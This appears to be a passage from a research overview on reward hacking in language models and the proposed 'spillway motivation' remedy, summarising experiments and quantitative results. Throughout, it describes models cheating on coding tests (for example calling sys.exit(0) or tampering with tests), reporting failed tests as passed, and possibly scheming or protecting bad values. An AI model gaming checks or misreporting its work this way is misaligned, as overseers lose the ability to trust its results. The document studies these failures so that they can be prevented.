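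The claim that reinforcing cooperation is harmless is much easier to defend in a narrower form. If a system will do the same kinds of task in use as in training, and competent people will keep reviewing its work, the developer can rely on its conduct and worry less about its reasons. A payment that hardly varies from task to task also changes the weights very little. Under those conditions, rewarding cooperation is probably safer than repeatedly punishing a system for trying to get reward. The argument weakens as the developer gives the system more unfamiliar or unreviewed work, which is the work Mallen most wants paid systems to do.

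Redwood Research acknowledges that a relaxed attitude to motives has other drawbacks. If developers accept some strange wishes as harmless, an AI could pass off serious misbehaviour as another harmless quirk. If a trial reveals a wish for reward, researchers might also wrongly attribute some worrying behaviour to it. And a satisfied AI gives researchers fewer natural examples of misconduct to study. Mallen thinks the benefits outweigh this last drawback, and it would be odd to leave an AI dissatisfied just to watch it misbehave.

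The perfect-labels experiment would be easy to adapt to payment. A researcher could collect cooperative answers written under an offer of reward, along with the reasoning behind them, and train three copies of a model. The first would train with the offer in the prompt, the second with the offer removed but the reasoning kept, and the third on the final answers alone. If the second copy became more responsive to its grader than the other two, developers would know to keep reasoning about payment out of their training data. If none of the three changed, the benign view would have its first direct support.

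## Could developers safely strengthen a controlled form of reward-seeking on purpose?

If flawed rewards are going to strengthen some unwanted motive anyway, developers could try to choose which one. Anders Woodruff and Alex Mallen proposed this in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*. Before reinforcement learning, the developer would give the model a desire to score well on its current task. When the model earned reward by cheating, training would strengthen that desire instead of a worse one, such as a desire for power. In deployment, the developer would truthfully promise the model the maximum score, so the desire to score well would give it no further reason to cheat.

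Woodruff and Mallen call this wish a spillway motivation, after the channel that carries floodwater safely past a dam. Rewards teach a model useful skills, but rewards for cheating can also give it dangerous motives unless there is a safer motive for them to strengthen. Woodruff and Mallen accept that training will make the model more reward-seeking, so the safety of their proposal depends on what kind of reward-seeker the model becomes.

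### The traits the wish should have

The wish for a high score has to be easy to satisfy. Scores in training run from 0 to 1, and the model should regard 1 as enough, so that a stronger wish is no harder to satisfy. This addresses the fear that payments would eventually stop satisfying the model. Redwood Research also defines the score as whatever the developer's scoring function would give the work, regardless of what score is recorded. Some students similarly take pride in having done what the teacher was looking for, even if the teacher writes down the wrong mark. A model with that attitude would gain nothing by breaking into the database that holds its scores.

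The model must also believe what developers tell it about scores, or their promises will not satisfy it. Training prompts often contain fictions, such as a user who does not exist, so Woodruff and Mallen would make these promises in the reserved, truthful part of the prompt mentioned in section four. Trust would also help developers correct cheating. Some models explain their cheating as what the user wanted, but a model that openly wants a high score could accept a developer's word that it had cheated for the score, and stop.

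Keeping the wish stable would address the concern that a harmless wish could grow into a larger ambition during a long deployment, as the model reflects or reads other agents' notes. Limiting the wish to the current task would produce the on-episode kind of reward-seeker described in section six, which has little reason to protect other copies or hide its motives. Developers could encourage this limit by sometimes changing the recorded reward after a task has ended, so that a model would gain no advantage in training from caring about later records.

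The last trait is indifference to scores that outsiders offer, which addresses the worry about bribery. Ordinary training does little to produce this indifference because it includes no offers from outsiders. Developers would have to rely on what they taught the model beforehand or stage such offers themselves.

### The same coding task in training and in use

Woodruff and Mallen illustrate the plan with a request for a Python script. During training, the model cannot pass every test honestly, but it knows that calling sys.exit(0) ends the program early and signals success. It wants the maximum score, so it uses the trick. In deployment, the model gets the same request and knows the same trick, but it expects the maximum score whatever it does. It keeps trying to fix the script and tells the user if it fails.

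Suppose, for illustration, that a full score is worth 0.7 to the model and dealing honestly with the user is worth 0.3. In training, cheating is worth 0.7 and honest failure 0.3, so the model cheats. If the developer guarantees the full score either way, cheating is still worth 0.7, but honest failure is worth 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, so the model chooses honesty. A model that didn't care about dealing honestly with the user would be indifferent, because the guarantee only removes the gain from cheating.

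Now suppose the model suspects that the tests will still set its score. If q is its confidence in the promise, honest failure is worth 0.7q + 0.3, which beats cheating only when q is above about 57%. If training had reduced the value of honesty to 0.05 and raised the value of the score to 0.95, q would have to be above about 95%. The model therefore needs more trust in its developers to choose honest failure as its desire for a score displaces better motives.

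The wording of the promise also matters. Redwood Research's sample prompt guarantees the score as long as the model faithfully attempts its tasks, but then states that the scoring function gives the maximum unconditionally. A model might be unsure which statement to rely on. Rewarding only good conduct would discourage dangerous actions, but Woodruff and Mallen warn that it might also lead the model to focus on making its actions look harmless.

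### Whether the wish would crowd out better motives

Woodruff and Mallen are unsure how much concern for the user would survive training. Wanting a high score is enough to earn the maximum reward, so that desire could displace the model's other motives. Later training in good values might not restore them, because a model that wants a high score would behave well in that training to get one.

The rule for competing motives in section two shows both the plan's appeal and this danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a task has faulty tests and only cheating earns reward. The average reward is then 0.25.

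| What guides the attempt | Share at first | Reward | Push from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, which leads to honest failure | 75% | 0 | −0.188 |
| The instilled wish for a high score | 20% | 1 | +0.150 |
| An automatic habit of cheating | 4% | 1 | +0.030 |
| A desire for power | 1% | 1 | +0.008 |

The instilled wish accounts for 80% of the total gain and the desire for power only 4%, as the proposal intends. But helpfulness loses as much as the other motives gain. If only a tenth of tasks had faulty tests, and all four motives did equally well on the rest, each motive would change in the same direction but by a tenth as much. Helpfulness would do better if several motives contributed to each decision, because honest successes would then strengthen it too.

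Woodruff and Mallen hope that developers can teach the model to associate its wish for a high score with good character, so that strengthening one also strengthens the other. They think deeply instilled values might survive if nothing in training works against them, but faulty tests do work against honesty. Developers could also keep training the model on examples of good behaviour, which might maintain its values without reinforcing its wish for a high score.

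*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, September 2026) bears on the first of these hopes. It tested whether teaching a model in advance can change what it learns from being rewarded for cheating. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix faults. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after they rewarded it for cheating on coding problems, it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its training runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

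The method did work for an association the model did not already have. Jose and Stastny wrote other documents describing reward hackers as inclined to judge actions by their consequences. Rewarding a model for cheating then made it reason that way more often about ethical questions. They conclude that training on this scale can add new associations but does not easily override those left by pretraining.

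This is a problem for the spillway plan because Woodruff and Mallen hope to replace the existing association between reward hacking and motives such as power-seeking. Developers might link cheating to an innocent wish for a high score without breaking its link to worse motives. Interviews could also mislead them, since the model in the experiment gave all the right answers about reward hacking. But the study covers only one model and one set of tasks, and its documents did not try to instil a wish that a promise could satisfy.

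### The first trial of the whole plan

*Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations*, published in May 2026, reports the experiments that Woodruff and Mallen had announced. The researchers trained the same Llama model on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI with a mild, easily satisfied desire for a high score. They then trained it on 200 worked examples in which PRISM-4 had no guaranteed score, reasoned about its desire and cheated. Next, they used reinforcement learning on coding problems that each had one wrong test, so that only cheating earned reward. After this training, they gave the model new problems and told it that its score would be 1 whatever it did.

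| Preparation and training | Cheating on new problems |
|---|---|
| Documents and worked examples, then a promised score of 1 | about 10% |
| Documents alone, then a promised score of 1 | about 100% |
| No preparation, general permission to cheat during training | about 50% |
| No preparation, instructions during training that named the exact cheat | about 0% |

The last two rows are forms of inoculation prompting, and the third row shows the best result among the general permissions the researchers tried. The comparison is uneven because those models had no preparatory training. Naming the exact cheat worked best, but a developer who knows the cheat can usually detect and penalise it anyway.

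A fall to 10% is encouraging, but it does not show that the promise satisfied a wish. Readers of *early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* pointed out that the model might instead have learned to cheat after one kind of prompt and not after another. Repeating the experiment with two unrelated labels in place of "unsatiated" and "satiated" would test this. When it had no promised score, the model also cheated on simple tasks with correct tests, where an honest answer would have earned full marks. The researchers attribute this to their worked examples, which showed only cheating for that condition.

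The preparation may also have helped by leaving less cheating for reinforcement learning to teach, so less could spread to problems with a promised score. Before reinforcement learning began, the prepared model already cheated on about 40% of problems, but almost never when promised a score of 1. Six of 95 runs did not fit this explanation.

Every training problem was faulty, so the model learned nothing useful from them. The researchers acknowledge that leaving the model untrained would have worked best. A more realistic trial would teach real skills, and the cheats in reinforcement learning would be harder to detect than those in the worked examples.

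### Cheating that a promise may not stop

Woodruff and Mallen accept that the plan would fail against reflexive reward hacks, which are tricks a model uses automatically in certain situations, such as always trying sys.exit(0). They think training would be more likely to strengthen a prominent wish for a high score than to create new reflexes, and that reflexes are easier to notice and train away.

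They also suggest occasionally reversing the scoring rule and telling the model when it is reversed, so that the model has to think about its score before acting. This could make the model more dependent on what it reads about reward. The MoneyWorld models described in section six learned to follow a dashboard when they had to read it to find out what was rewarded.

Recent evidence suggests that much cheating is not purely reflexive. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. Two Claude models never cheated, and the other five cheated in 65% to 100% of attempts. In 97% of the cheating attempts, the model recognised the contradiction in its reasoning. When told that the specification took priority and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, the seven models did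 not cheat in any of 280 further attempts.

If the cheating were a rigid reflex, it probably would not have disappeared so easily. But the instruction also made clear what the user wanted, so the result does not show that the models had been cheating because they wanted a high score. The instruction worked without instilling any wish in the models, which makes it a simpler remedy wherever developers can foresee the conflict.

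Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared instinctive and deliberate cheating by varying how long models reasoned. Extra thought should reduce instinctive cheating but may increase deliberate cheating. All six models compared cheated more at high effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. However, two Claude models cheated at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting. Both kinds of cheating probably exist, and a promised score should help mainly with the deliberate kind.

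When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models in the same study to skip any data-entry task they couldn't complete, invented answers fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. A similar way to opt out worked less well on programming tasks. They also compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, the version with more reinforcement learning for reasoning cheated more often than its predecessor, by 32% to 170%. Anything developers do to prepare a model before this training would therefore have to withstand considerable pressure towards cheating.

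Repeated failure seems to be one trigger for cheating. In an exploratory analysis, Ozer and Nti found that telling three models about earlier failures and criticism raised their cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while threatening to shut them down made no difference. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a corresponding state inside three models. They had each model write cheating-free stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two.

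In Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight Chinese model, the "going badly" activity rose over the ten turns before the model tampered with a test, then fell sharply. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues moderately suppressed this activity, cheating on one impossible task fell from 97% to 39%. Stronger suppression ended the cheating, but the model began reporting failed tests as passed. The pattern was weaker in Google's Gemma. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the activity was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat.

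A promised score might reduce this activity if it reflects what the model expects to score. But the activity may be a response to failed tests, which the model would still see. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did not test such a promise, but they warn that if cheating relieves this state and also earns reward, reinforcement learning could strengthen the tendency to cheat after repeated failure. The spillway plan allows training to reward that behavior, so a developer would need to check whether it continued once the score was certain.

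### Lost effort and better plans

A satisfied model might put in less effort (see section four). It might also become unable to use some skills it learned while pursuing a score, if those skills had become tied to that pursuit. Woodruff and Mallen suggest offering some extra score for good work, but admit that this could bring back the cheating.

*Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* suggests guaranteeing the model a reward of at least 0.99 out of 1 and training the nearly satisfied model on tasks that are easy to check. The remaining bonus of at most 0.01 might tempt the model very little, but section two showed that some training methods would give that bonus as much influence on the weights as a full point.

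Combining scattered habits into a single desire for a high score creates another risk, because the model can then look for new ways to get that score instead of only repeating tricks that worked before. Woodruff and Mallen concede that such a model might be better at scheming. Their main safeguard is to limit the desire to the current task. But Mallen, writing later for Redwood Research, expects preparation before reinforcement learning to become less effective as that training gets longer, because more training can wear away more of the traits that earn low reward.

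Developers could avoid adding a second motive by explaining to the model that training tasks are sometimes broken and that exploiting them does little harm. The model could then cheat in training to preserve the values it already had. Woodruff considers this promising but fears that a model taught to protect good values in this way might protect bad ones too. A model with bad values could then become a schemer with long-term aims. By contrast, a model that mainly wanted a high score would have more to lose from attempting a takeover, and developers would notice its misbehaviour more easily. Woodruff is quite uncertain how these advantages compare with the drawbacks of giving a model two competing motives.

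The spillway is a backup plan, and Woodruff and Mallen say developers who are confident of producing a well-meaning model may be better off without it. Making reward hacking prominent and acceptable can make it start sooner. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, nearly every model trained on the documents was cheating within 10 to 15 steps. But a model can develop a desire for reward even if developers don't train one in. OpenAI's o3 became more reward-seeking during the ordinary training that Højmark and colleagues studied, and nobody had chosen what would satisfy it.
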